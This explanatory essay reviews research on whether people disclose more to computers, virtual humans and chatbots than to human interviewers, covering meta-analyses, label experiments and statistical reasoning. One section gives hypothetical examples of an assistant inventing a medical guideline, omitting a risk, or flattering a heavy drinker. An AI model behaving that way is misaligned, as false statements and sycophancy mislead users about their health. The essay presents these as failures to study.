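# Why people disclose and reason differently with machines than with people

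## What does it mean to talk differently to a machine?

People now talk to machines about matters they once raised only with other people. They fill in health questionnaires on a screen, type symptoms to a clinic's chatbot and ask programs such as ChatGPT about their marriages. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied for decades whether people speak to a machine as they would to a person. A popular view is that they speak more freely because a machine cannot think less of them. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the evidence is inconsistent on whether chatbots reduce stigma and draw out sensitive information, although health services often introduce them on the assumption that they do.

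Some of the inconsistency comes from differing definitions. "Opening up" can mean saying more, saying something more private or saying something truer, and "a machine" can mean a form that doesn't reply or a program that chats. Talking differently also includes more than revealing secrets, since people may argue, justify themselves or weigh advice differently when no human is listening.

### Self-disclosure

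Self-disclosure is telling a person or machine personal information, thoughts or feelings. Researchers measure its amount, intimacy or truthfulness, and one can increase without the others.

The amount a person discloses is the easiest aspect to measure, since a researcher can count the facts revealed or simply the words. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) used software to count words about the self, emotions and social life in participants' messages. They treated the length of an answer separately, as a sign of how motivated the person was to take part. Counts are objective, but they can miss how personal a disclosure is, since a long message about work can reveal less than a brief mention of an affair.

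Assessing how intimate a disclosure is requires some judgement about its content. Social penetration theory, an account of how relationships develop, distinguishes the breadth of disclosure (how many topics) from its depth (how private they are). Negative emotions such as fear and distress form the deepest layer, according to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) sorted messages to chatbots into three levels. High-disclosure messages contained sensitive or emotionally vulnerable material, low-disclosure messages mentioned the user but contained no such material, and the rest did not mention the user.

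Truthfulness is the hardest to establish, because researchers seldom know the truth. Smoking is an exception because it can be checked with biological markers. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, cite evidence that surveys can underestimate the smoking rate by up to 9 percentage points compared with these markers. Where no such check exists, survey researchers usually assume that more admissions mean more honesty. That assumption is reasonable for shoplifting but less safe for behaviour that some people boast about, and Gnambs and Kaspar mention respondents who misrepresent themselves to win sympathy or interest.

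Many studies measure none of these and instead ask people how willing they would be to disclose. *The Rise of AI Companions*, as well as sorting messages, used seven questions about how comfortable people felt sharing personal things with chatbots. When people say how willing they would be to disclose, they are predicting their own behavior, and they can be wrong.

### The fear of being judged

Three more terms describe what happens when someone holds back or polishes an answer. The first, evaluation apprehension, is a person's worry about how an observer will judge what they say or do. It depends on the observer's judgement, not just on having other people present. The psychologist Nickolas Cottrell and colleagues showed this in 1968, when they found that people performed well-practised tasks differently in front of interested spectators, but not when two blindfolded people were in the room.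 Researchers usually measure the worry by questionnaire. In *Electronic Brainstorming With a Chatbot Partner*, for example, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I was afraid that my brainstorming partner would think badly of me."

Impression management means shaping what one says to look good to others, whether out of that worry or a simple wish to impress. In data, the result is socially desirable responding, where people give answers that look good instead of accurate ones. Krumpal (2011), in *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys*, describes how respondents underreport activities that others frown on and overreport those that others admire.

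People sometimes give flattering answers because they believe them. According to Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding*, the psychologist Delroy Paulhus began in the 1980s to separate this self-deception from impression management, the attempt to impress others. Self-deception limits how much a machine could improve the accuracy of people's answers. A heavy drinker who hides the habit from a doctor might admit it to a computer, but one who sincerely thinks of six beers a night as moderate will tell both the same thing.

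Talking to a machine also cannot draw more disclosure from someone with nothing to hide. The review *Sensitive questions in surveys* concludes that misreporting is common and largely situational, and that its extent depends partly on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report. Gnambs and Kaspar list two reasons for withholding information besides fear of judgement. A question may intrude on a taboo subject whatever the answer, or respondents may fear that a third party will see their answers. A machine that stores every word could plausibly reduce the fear of judgement but increase the fear of a leak.

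### Random assignment and effect sizes

Suppose researchers ask 200 adults, "On how many days in the past month did you have five or more drinks?" Half answer on a computer and half answer a human interviewer. If the participants choose which, the result is nearly worthless as evidence about machines, because heavy drinkers may be more likely to prefer the computer. Assigning each person at random makes the two groups alike on average in their drinking, shyness and everything else, so any difference beyond chance comes from how the researchers asked. Gnambs and Kaspar therefore left out studies that had let people choose.

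Now suppose the computer group reports an average of 4 days and the other group 3. Whether a gap of one day is large depends on how much people vary anyway. Hedges' g expresses the gap in standard deviations, the standard deviation being the usual measure of that variation:

g = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

A correction that matters only for small groups then shrinks the result slightly. If the standard deviation is 4 days, g is about 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When g is 0.2, about 58% of the higher group score above the lower group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference. When g is 0.8, about 79% do, so the groups overlap a great deal even when the effect is large.

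For yes-or-no questions, researchers often report a ratio instead. Gnambs and Kaspar divide the share of people who admit a behaviour on a computer by the share who admit it on paper, so that 1 means no difference and 1.2 means a fifth more admissions. (They call this an odds ratio, though strictly it is a ratio of proportions, and for common behaviours the two diverge.)

Every such figure is an estimate from a limited number of people, so the range of uncertainty around it matters as much as the estimate itself. This range is often given as a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis that pools the results of many studies, found that machines seemed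 less socially present than human partners by 0.28 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.52. The difference is probably real, but it could be anything from negligible to medium. Conversations with machines also seemed less natural, by 0.37 standard deviations, but that estimate rests on five studies, and its interval runs from 1.24 in favour of humans to 0.50 in favour of machines. This result is weak evidence either way, because an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that there is no difference, and only a narrow interval around zero would be good evidence that any difference is small.

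### Three comparisons and a question about drinking

The example above left open what "a computer" and "a human" were. Studies define these terms in at least three ways, which popular accounts tend not to distinguish.

Some researchers compare a form with an interviewer. One group answers a question about heavy drinking on a screen, and the other answers it in an interview. If the people at the screen report more heavy drinking, then removing the interviewer changed the answers. The computer itself may have had no effect, since a paper form also removes the interviewer. To find out what the computer adds, Gnambs and Kaspar compared computer forms with paper forms and excluded interviews. But people filling in a form on a computer are not talking to a machine in the ordinary sense, because the form does not reply, ask follow-up questions or express sympathy. Even a clear difference between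 computer and paper forms would therefore reveal little about chatbots.

In other experiments the participant does have a partner, and only the partner's label changes. Everyone gets the drinking question in the same words and the same chat window, but the researchers tell half the participants that a program is asking and the other half that a person is. The difference between the two groups is called the label effect. It measures the effect of believing that the other party is a machine or a human when what it says is held constant. A well-known 2014 experiment used this design with a virtual human, an animated conversational character on a screen. The design usually requires deception. Either a hidden operator speaks for the supposed machine, which researchers call the "Wizard of Oz" method, or an algorithm is presented as a person.

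If the "program" group reports more heavy drinking, belief alone has changed what people admit, but that conclusion depends on how well the researchers matched everything else. Zhou and colleagues accepted only studies in which the machine and the human had the same role and performed equally well, though they allowed voice and appearance to differ. Participants liked the machine less than the human by 0.54 standard deviations where the two looked different, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.06 where they looked the same.

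Participants also have to believe the label. Alsaad and colleagues asked 373 people to imagine a mental-health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Everyone got the same script, but one group saw it as a chat with "Dr. Johnny Doe", another saw it as a chat with an AI system called "MindGuideBot", and a third imagined the doctor in the room. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, whether they had chatted with a machine. The MindGuideBot group averaged 5.92, and the doctor-chat group averaged 5.12. Many people in the doctor-chat group evidently thought the doctor was a machine too, so the study is a weak test of the label.

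It is also a study of imagined behaviour, which can differ from real behaviour. Zhou and colleagues compared how people rated human and machine partners on qualities such as rapport and empathy. In studies that asked people to imagine a described encounter, they rated machines 0.71 standard deviations lower than humans. In studies where people took part in an exchange, the ratings did not differ significantly.

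The third approach is to compare a real machine with a real human and let each speak in its own way. For example, one group might discuss its drinking with a nurse and another with a chatbot. This is the most useful comparison for a clinic choosing between the two, because it measures what the clinic would get, but it is the least useful for explaining the result. If patients tell the chatbot more, it may be because they were told it was a machine, or because it replied at once, wrote more warmly or asked one more question. If the nurse was in the room and the chatbot on a phone, the reason may be typing. In the imagined consultation, people were clearly less willing to disclose to the chatbot than to the doctor in the room. But they were also less willing to disclose to a doctor over text chat, and the further drop from that doctor to the chatbot was small enough to be chance. If researchers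 had compared only the chatbot and the doctor in the room, they might have attributed the whole gap to the machine.

Kleinert and colleagues separated the effect of a partner's words from the effect of the partner's label. Students at German universities took turns with an unseen partner answering increasingly personal questions. The partner's answers had been written beforehand, some by other students and some by a language model playing fictional students. The researchers varied the label independently of the author, so some participants read human answers labelled as AI and others read AI answers labelled as human. When participants believed their partner was human, the AI's answers made them feel closer to the partner than the human answers did. The AI label reduced closeness and led participants to write less. A plain comparison of an AI with a human would have combined these opposing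 effects into one number, which might have been near zero.

None of the three comparisons shows whether anyone's count of drinking days is correct. Researchers would need an outside check for that, such as a blood test for recent alcohol use.

### Assistants and honesty failures

Most of the machines in these experiments were simple. The studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled relied largely on fixed rules, older forms of machine learning or hidden operators, and the generative AI studies they found did not meet their criteria. Today people mostly confide in assistants, which are general-purpose chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it, so an assistant composes a new reply to whatever the user types. It can respond to a confession about drinking with questions,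 comfort or advice, and the advice can be wrong.

Reliance means adopting or acting on an assistant's answer, whether or not the answer is right. It is not a fault in itself, since relying on a correct answer is usually sensible. An honesty failure is an assistant's false statement, misleading omission or insincere agreement, whether or not anyone instructed the assistant to produce it. It does not require an intention to deceive, because the user is equally misinformed without one. For example, a user might drink six beers a night, take sleeping pills and ask whether this is all right. A reply that invents a medical guideline permitting it is a false statement. A reply that discusses calories but leaves out the pills is a misleading omission. A reply that calls the habit a well-earned way to unwind, because the user plainly hopes to hear that, is insincere agreement. It is also sycophancy,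 which is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Popular accounts of how people talk to assistants claim that people are more candid with machines than with one another, and that this candour makes them easier to influence. Evidence for the first claim would not by itself support the second. A man who tells an assistant about his drinking gives it details it can use to tailor its advice, and he may have let down his guard. But he may have confided in it because he already trusted it, in which case trust explains both the disclosure and his readiness to take the advice. To establish the second claim, researchers would have to show that the act of disclosing changes how far a person goes along with the assistant's reply.

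## Do people admit more to a computer than to a human interviewer?

In 1966, MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, one of the first programs that could hold a typed conversation. ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords and used a script to turn the user's words into a reply. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects back what a patient says, so someone who typed that they were unhappy might get a question about being unhappy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

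Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to his chatbot, ELIZA. Most people would dislike their boss reading over their shoulder, whatever they were typing to. Writers often retell the story as proof that people confide in machines, but it doesn't show whether she would have told a human therapist the same things in private.

Early work on computer interviews had more practical aims. Slack, Hicks and colleagues (1966), in *A Computer-Based Medical-History System*, described a program that took allergy histories. Patients read questions on a screen and pressed one of four keys, and each answer determined the next question. The computer then printed the significant answers for immediate use. Slack and Slack (1972) wrote in *Patient-Computer Dialogue* that doctors were "busy, expensive, and sometimes hard to find", and that a computer could do some of their interviewing.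 Slack and Slack also wanted patients to talk aloud during the interview, prompted by the text on the screen.

Reports of greater candour soon followed. In 1973 the psychiatrist John Greist and colleagues tested a computer interview about suicide risk. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) write in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* that patients liked it better than the usual methods and gave more honest answers. They also count a 1968 study by Warner Slack and Lawrence Van Cura among the first signs that people are more open with an automated interviewer. These were single studies of a technology that few patients had used, but by the 1990s there were enough studies to pool their results.

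### Computer forms, paper forms and interviews

*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 experiments with comparison groups, published between 1969 and 1994. On average, people disclosed more on a computer by 0.33 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39). But the results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, and removing six extreme studies lowered the average to 0.21.

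Much of the variation depended on what the computer replaced. In 15 comparisons with a face-to-face interview, the difference was 0.62, so about 73% of the computer group disclosed more than the average person in an interview. In 30 comparisons with a paper form, it was 0.20. The difference was also larger for sensitive information, such as mental health or a criminal record (0.35), than for milder matters, such as complaints about a product (0.16). It was larger among medical and psychiatric patients than among students or other adults. Weisband and Kiesler suggest that patients have more to fear from what others do with their answers, but add that patients may also have known less about computers.

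The effect shrank over the years, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to much less in those from 1992 to 1994. Students, who presumably knew computers best, did not show a smaller effect than other adults, so growing familiarity with computers poorly explains the decline. Changes in the software may have contributed. Early programs often prevented people from going back to change an answer, as they could on paper, so some of the extra disclosure may have been answers that people would have crossed out.

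Gnambs and Kaspar extended the comparison with paper to 2010 and restricted it to concrete behaviours such as drug use, sex and shoplifting. Their 460 comparisons covered about 125,000 people. Admissions were 1.19 times as common on a computer as on paper, with an interval of roughly 1.11 to 1.28. If 10% of people admit to something on paper, about 12% would on a computer. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for substance use. For delinquency, and for having been abused or having attempted suicide, the ratio was too close to 1 to rule out chance.

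The computer increased disclosure most on the most sensitive questions, such as those about heroin or cocaine, and it had a larger effect when people were alone. In the American studies, the researchers' statistical model predicted a ratio of 1.61 for people who answered by themselves and 1.18 for people who answered near other test takers. The presence of a supervisor made no clear difference. A teenager in a classroom may worry more about a classmate who can see the screen than about the researcher at the front. The predicted ratio fell from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000 but had recovered to 1.19 by 2005, when many surveys had moved to the web, so novelty alone can't explain the changes over time.

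Other meta-analyses found little or no difference. Dodou and de Winter (2014) stated their conclusion in the title, *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys*. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* pooled studies that used scales of social desirability, personality and psychological symptoms, and found an average difference of 0.01 between computer and paper.

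These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. A social desirability scale contains statements such as "I never regret my decisions", rather than questions about crimes or drugs, and researchers treat agreement with many of them as a sign that a person is polishing their image. Admitting to a few regrets carries little risk on paper or on a screen, so people have little fear for a computer to reduce, whereas admitting to heroin use could have serious consequences. The scales are also an imperfect measure of polishing, since some people who score high are unusually conscientious and are describing themselves accurately.

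The findings also seem to conflict more than they do because they are reported in different units. A rise from 10% to 12% is about 0.1 standard deviations on a common conversion, half of what researchers conventionally call small, even though it sounds substantial as a percentage. An effect of that size matters to an epidemiologist estimating how many people use heroin, but a typical experiment with a hundred participants would not detect it. All these null results also come from comparing computers with paper, so they do not contradict the much larger gap that Weisband and Kiesler found between computers and interviewers.

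Few studies have checked whether the extra admissions are true, but on balance those that have suggest that people answer more accurately on a computer, at least compared with an interviewer. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, randomly assigned recent university graduates to different survey methods and compared their answers with the university's files. Graduates who answered on the web hid bad grades less than those who spoke to a telephone interviewer. Gnambs and Kaspar describe two more such checks. In one, people's reports of risky sex predicted their infections better when a computer asked the questions than when an interviewer did. In the other, reports of drug use matched biological tests more closely on a computer than on paper, though the comparison was only descriptive. However, Gnambs and Kaspar also cite work in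 which anonymity increased admissions of undesirable behaviour but made the answers less accurate, apparently because people who can't be held to account also take less care.

### Believing that nobody is listening

Researchers at the University of Southern California built a virtual human who, unlike a silent form, could speak, nod and ask follow-up questions. She asked things like "How easy is it for you to get a good night's sleep?" and expressed sympathy at bad news. She could run on software alone, or a hidden operator could choose her questions and nods from a prepared library. This let Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), vary what participants believed about her independently of who really controlled her.

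The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist and randomly gave them one of two explanations. They told some participants that artificial intelligence was choosing the character's responses, and told the others that she was like a puppet and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. Within each group, some participants talked to an automated version of the character and others to a version with a human operator. A person who thought only software was present might therefore have had a human listening.

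The researchers dropped 21 sessions because the operator had learned which explanation the participant had heard, and 64 more because participants gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the character. They also lost nine sessions to software failures, which left 145 people in the analysis. Dropping the 64 who had not absorbed the explanation is understandable in a study of belief, but it removed more than a quarter of the sample because of an answer given after random assignment. The people who remained in the two groups may therefore have differed in ways that the original groups did not.

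After the interview, participants rated how much they had feared the interviewer's judgement. Those who believed software controlled the interviewer averaged 16.5 points, and those who believed a human operator did averaged 18.6. The paper reports this as a difference of 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and test statistic imply about 0.39, a small-to-medium effect. A second questionnaire measured impression management through participants' agreement with flattering statements about themselves. The software group scored about a third of a standard deviation lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. As expected, self-deception scores did not differ reliably.

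Whether a person or a computer really controlled the character had no detectable effect on fear or impression management. People found the automated version less usable because it made more mistakes, but the mistakes evidently did not make them more guarded.

This is the cleanest early evidence for a label effect, since the face, the voice and the library of questions were the same for everyone. It has two weaknesses. One is that the study measured how people felt about the interview and how they described themselves on a form afterwards, but did not count disclosures. Gratch and colleagues acknowledge this, although they argue that the impression management scale is a covert measure, since people do not realise what it tests. The other is that the explanation given to the second group combined a human partner with an unseen stranger watching a screen, and the stranger may have been what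 bothered people. One participant said, "I wish you hadn't told me that other people were in the other room."

Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and two colleagues reported further measures in a 2014 article in *Computers in Human Behavior*, which appears to draw on the same interviews and so should not count as a second experiment. People who believed they were talking to software showed sadness more intensely on their faces, and observers who rated the interviews judged them more willing to disclose. These measures do not rely on participants' descriptions of their own feelings, which answers part of the first objection. USC Today, the university's news service, went further and reported that people had been "more honest about their symptoms". Sad expressions and observers' ratings are signs of openness, but they cannot establish that an answer was true. The researchers' explanation, which appeared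 in Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, was "the sense that no one is observing or judging", which concerns the absence of an observer at least as much as the machine.

### Soldiers and the virtual interviewer

The same research group then tried the virtual human on people with a strong reason to keep quiet. American soldiers returning from deployment fill in an official health form that asks about symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and their answers enter their military records. Many fear they will lose a posting or a security clearance if they admit to symptoms.

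Lucas and colleagues studied 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan. Each soldier answered questions about three symptoms (unwanted memories, avoidance and jumpiness) on the official form, on an anonymous computer version of it, and in a longer conversation with a virtual human. Two coders who did not know the soldier's other answers recorded each reply in the conversation as yes or no. Technical failures reduced the sample to 24. On average, soldiers reported 0.25 of the three symptoms on the official form (about 6 across the group), 0.33 on the anonymous version (about 8) and 0.79 to the virtual human (about 19).

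The gap between the virtual human and either form was statistically significant, but with so few soldiers, a handful of answers could have changed the result. The wording also differed. For example, the form asked whether soldiers had had nightmares in the past month, while the virtual human said "Can you tell me about any bad dreams", which assumes there may be some. So the researchers ran a second study in which the anonymous form used the virtual human's exact words. They recruited 132 soldiers and veterans, and 126 completed both versions. Participants reported an average of 1.05 symptoms on the form and 1.21 to the virtual human, a difference that chance could produce about 8 times in 100.

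The difference was clearer among people who scored below the median on a separate symptom checklist. On average, they reported 0.17 symptoms on the form and 0.53 to the virtual human, while people with higher scores reported about the same number each time. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the virtual human could find people whom ordinary screening misses. That is possible, but some of the rise may be an artefact of the low starting point, because people who report almost nothing on a form can hardly report less the second time.

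Neither study rules out two other explanations. First, everyone completed the anonymous form before meeting the virtual human, so the form may have reminded them of symptoms they then mentioned. Second, spoken questions let people answer at length, whereas a form only lets them tick a box. A soldier who would not tick "yes" to avoiding reminders of the war might still describe leaving places early, which a coder would then count as avoidance.

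More importantly for the popular claim, no soldier in either study spoke to a human interviewer. The research compared a talking machine with a silent one. If the result is sound, soldiers reported more symptoms because of the conversation, which a human can also provide.

### When the machine has a face

People may be less candid with a computer that has a conversational manner. In *When the Interface Is a Face* (1996), Lee Sproull and colleagues compared people who answered questions from a talking face on a computer screen with people who read the questions as text. Those who saw the face were more keyed up and presented themselves in a more positive light. They knew the face belonged to a machine, but apparently still felt they had something like an audience.

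Other evidence suggests that this effect can grow with repeated use. Gratch and colleagues cite a 2013 dissertation by Laura Vardoulakis on systems that patients used repeatedly to track their health. Patients who dealt with a virtual human gave increasingly flattering answers over time, while those who used a text system gave less flattering ones. The 2014 experiment could not have detected such a change because it gave each participant only a single laboratory interview. But a face does not always have this effect. Weisband and Kiesler mention an unpublished study in which a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not inhibit people the way the interviewer's real presence did, so perhaps the face has to move and talk.

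The effect of a face also depends on who is looking at it. In *Virtual Humans Elicit Socially Anxious Interactants' Verbal Self-Disclosure* (2010), Sin-Hwa Kang and Jonathan Gratch compared conversations with a virtual human and video conversations with a real person. Participants with more social anxiety revealed more about themselves, and more intimate things, to the virtual human. The researchers had described the virtual humans as avatars, meaning on-screen stand-ins for a real person. Participants who believed this thought a human was listening and opened up anyway, probably because they didn't have to face that person rather than because they preferred a machine.

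### Anonymity and the machine

People can feel anonymous because nobody has their name, nobody is in the room, or nobody is following their answers as they give them. An ordinary interview meets none of these conditions, while answering on a computer usually meets the last two and often the first.

Most of the increase in disclosure seen with computers, compared with interviewers, also occurs with paper questionnaires. Gnambs and Kaspar report, from the review *Sensitive questions in surveys*, that people admitted to illegal drug use about 1.3 times as often when they filled in the survey themselves as when an interviewer asked the questions. In the same review, replacing paper with a computer raised admissions by a further factor of 1.08. In Gnambs and Kaspar's own larger sample, that factor was 1.19. In Weisband and Kiesler's figures, disclosure to a computer was 0.62 standard deviations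 higher than to an interviewer and 0.20 higher than on paper, which suggests that paper shares about two-thirds of the computer's advantage over the interviewer. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different studies.

Anonymity can also matter a great deal, especially when the answers have consequences. In a 2011 study that Lucas and colleagues describe, soldiers who filled in the post-deployment health form anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the official forms had recorded. Only about half of the 3,502 soldiers chose to fill in the anonymous form, though, and those with symptoms to report may have been more willing to do so. The 24 National Guard soldiers showed no reliable difference between the named and anonymous forms, but a group that small could easily fail to show one.

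*Social desirability, anonymity, and Internet-based questionnaires* reports a randomised trial that compared people who answered anonymously or under their names, on the web or on paper. Anonymity and the web each reduced socially desirable responding. As expected, scores were lowest among anonymous web users and highest among people who signed a paper form, so the web seemed to have an effect beyond that of anonymity. Later meta-analyses of similar scales put this additional effect close to zero, so the result for anonymity is more reliable.

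The only effect left to attribute to the machine itself is the label effect in the 2014 virtual-human experiment, about a third of a standard deviation on questionnaires. Even this may not be due to the machine, because the participants who believed in an operator also believed that she was watching them. An older survey technique suggests that being watched at that moment matters more. Gratch and colleagues describe face-to-face interviews in which the interviewer reads out a question and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet, which is then sealed in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way. They know that somebody will eventually open the envelope, just as the allergy patients of 1966 could expect a doctor to read the printout, but they do not have to watch anyone's reaction.

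## Do people disclose more to modern chatbots than to people?

Unlike a paper or computer form, which removes the interviewer, a chatbot takes the interviewer's place. The best evidence on this substitution is that people on average disclose about as much to a machine as to a human who does the same job equally well, contrary to the popular claim that they disclose more to machines. Zhou and colleagues estimate that disclosure to machines is 0.025 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.21), which means that about 51% of people talking to a machine disclose more than the average person talking to a human.

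### The evidence up to 2024

Zhou and colleagues searched four databases in February 2024, found 11,456 records and read 815 articles in full. They included 162 studies. Nine of these measured self-disclosure and reported a total of 21 results.

These studies matched the two partners' roles and performance, so the estimate leaves out practical advantages a real chatbot may have, such as being available at three in the morning. It therefore doesn't predict whether a clinic's patients would tell a particular chatbot more than they would tell a nurse.

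Zhou and colleagues used a Bayes factor to tell a true absence of difference from a mere lack of evidence. It compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is a difference ÷ probability of the data if there is none

For self-disclosure the factor was 0.089, meaning the data were about 11 times as probable if people disclose equally to machines and humans than if they don't. The odds that there is no difference also depend on what one believed beforehand. Someone who had thought a difference three times as likely as none should now think "no difference" nearly four times as likely as a difference. The factor also depends on the size of the difference being tested, so it is stronger evidence against a medium effect than against a slight one. Zhou and colleagues' main results held when they repeated their analyses with other assumed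 sizes. Their method could also detect differences, since it found that people are less generous towards machines.

Nine studies do not rule out exceptions. Zhou and colleagues included only healthy adults, whereas the 1996 meta-analysis of computer forms found its largest effects among medical and psychiatric patients. Most of the 162 studies observed a single encounter, and none used generative AI.

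The average could also hide opposite effects for different topics. Suppose that in five of the nine studies people discussed embarrassing matters and disclosed 0.15 standard deviations more to the machine, while in the other four they discussed ordinary matters and disclosed 0.15 less. The average would be about 0.02, almost exactly what Zhou and colleagues found. They estimated that 45% of the variation between the disclosure results reflected real differences, about what such a split would produce in studies of typical size. But the variation was not statistically significant, so they did not test what might explain it. With only nine studies, such a test would have had little chance of finding an explanation.

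### Experiments with chatbots

*Digital Confessions* (Croes, Antheunis and colleagues, 2024) compared disclosure to a human and to a chatbot among 286 people, and varied how much empathy the partner showed. People who talked to the chatbot feared judgement less, as the popular claim predicts, but they rated their disclosures as no more intimate than people who talked to the human rated theirs.

People also trusted the human more, but neither fear nor trust directly affected how intimate their disclosures were, so opposing effects of the two probably don't explain the lack of a difference. Only feeling anonymous directly affected intimacy, and people can feel anonymous with a human stranger online. The experiment could have missed a difference smaller than about a third of a standard deviation, the size it could detect fairly reliably. It also relied on people's own ratings of how intimate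 their disclosures were.

Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and two colleagues in which 22 adults each talked to two identical chatbots. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. Both followed the same script about health, work, social life and personal goals. Participants wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting.

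Most of them suspected that Sam was also a chatbot. Laban concludes that the introduction changed how they behaved even when they didn't believe it. That may be right, since people often answer a named person more fully out of habit or politeness. But everyone met both partners, and participants who noticed that only the introduction had changed could have guessed what the researchers were looking for. With 22 people, the result is suggestive at best. It also depends on what counts as disclosure, because the shorter answers to D12 expressed stronger emotions, both positive and negative.

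Kleinert and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger experiment. They compared AI and human labels for the conversation partner among 334 of their 492 students, who answered eight personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory was. Those who thought their partner was an AI wrote about 182 words, compared with 198 among those who thought it was human. Words about the self, emotions and social life made up 34% of the text in both groups, so the averages imply roughly 62 such words for a supposed AI and 68 for a supposed human. The AI label seems to have made people put in slightly less effort without making them more guarded or more open.

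However, these counts can miss how risky a disclosure is. "I love my family" would score 100%, while "The drinking started again after the diagnosis" would score close to zero.

The partner's words also had an effect. Among students who all believed their partner was human, those who read answers written by a language model used slightly more personal words (34.8%, compared with 33.3% for those who read human answers). If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 5 times in 100, so the evidence is borderline. The students who read the model's answers also felt closer to their partner, scoring 4.5 on a nine-step scale compared with 3.9. In small talk, those who read human answers felt closer, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

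Kleinert and colleagues attribute the language model's advantage to its apparent openness. Personal words made up 38% of its answers and 32% of the human ones. But the human answers came from students who had about 90 seconds for each question and expected to be matched with someone in the same room. These students may have been more guarded than people writing alone at home. Each source also provided only six sets of answers, so a few unusually reserved students could have made humans in general look reserved.

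The AI label does not reduce closeness in every setting. In *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026) showed 307 people ten answers from a potential partner's dating profile, all written by a language model. Labelling the partner as human or AI made no significant difference to how close people felt. These participants only read and rated the answers, while those in the German study wrote about themselves. If the AI label mainly makes people put in less effort, it would have less influence on those who have nothing to write.

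### Whether confiding in a chatbot helps

In a 2018 study of 98 people on an online chat platform, Ho, Hancock and Miner compared the effects of confiding in a chatbot and in a human. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that people who confided in a chatbot gained as much emotionally, psychologically and in their relationship with their chat partner as those who confided in a human. Sharing feelings brought more psychological benefit than sharing facts.

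This result predates today's assistants and is still a reason to take conversations with machines seriously, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that the two kinds of partner are equally good. If the 98 people were split evenly between them, the study could reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for human listeners.

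The benefit might also come from putting feelings into words, which people can do in a diary too. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites two studies of people in a bad mood. In one, they benefited more from talking to a robot than from writing in a journal, and in the other, more than from posting on social media. A partner that responds therefore seems to add to the benefit of putting feelings into words, even when the partner is a machine.

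### Conditions that might favour the chatbot

Even if people disclose as much to chatbots as to other people on average, many may tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, provided that others tell it less. If people hold back because they fear judgement, a machine should increase disclosure most on embarrassing topics. The comparisons of computer and paper forms fit this prediction, since the computer made the most difference on the most sensitive questions.

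The label experiments barely tested whether people disclose shameful things more readily to a chatbot. Warren-Smith and colleagues chose neutral topics, and a treasured memory is personal without being shameful. Kleinert and colleagues also excluded students who had mental health problems or misused alcohol or drugs. This was a sensible precaution in a study that deceived its participants, but it removed many students who had something to hide.

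Alsaad and colleagues used a stigmatised topic in their imagined consultation, but people were still less willing to disclose to the chatbot than to a doctor in person. That gap was 0.59 standard deviations, while the gap between the chatbot and a doctor on text chat was an inconclusive 0.22. Participants also did not report feeling less inhibited with the chatbot. Someone who is hearing voices may care more about getting treatment, which a doctor can provide, than about avoiding embarrassment.

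These participants were predicting their own behaviour, though, and there is some reason to distrust such predictions about sensitive topics. In *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) observed what 222 people actually told a chatbot. Privacy concerns reduced disclosure, but less so when the information was highly sensitive, and people who trusted the chatbot did not necessarily tell it more. Zhang and Zhu conclude that actual sharing works differently from the intention to share. They did not compare the chatbot with a human partner, so their study cannot show whether people would have told a person less.

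The same limitation applies to *Tapping into Key Drivers*, in which 216 people imagined giving health information to ChatGPT. They were less likely to provide information that revealed more about them. People are evidently still reluctant to share sensitive information with a machine, but they might be even more reluctant to share it with a person.

Who the human is may matter as much as the topic. In most of these experiments, the human was a stranger, such as another student or a research assistant, who had no power over the participant and would probably never meet them again. Replacing that stranger with a chatbot removes little risk. An employee hiding a drinking problem from a manager, or a soldier who fears losing a security clearance, has much more to gain from a listener without authority.

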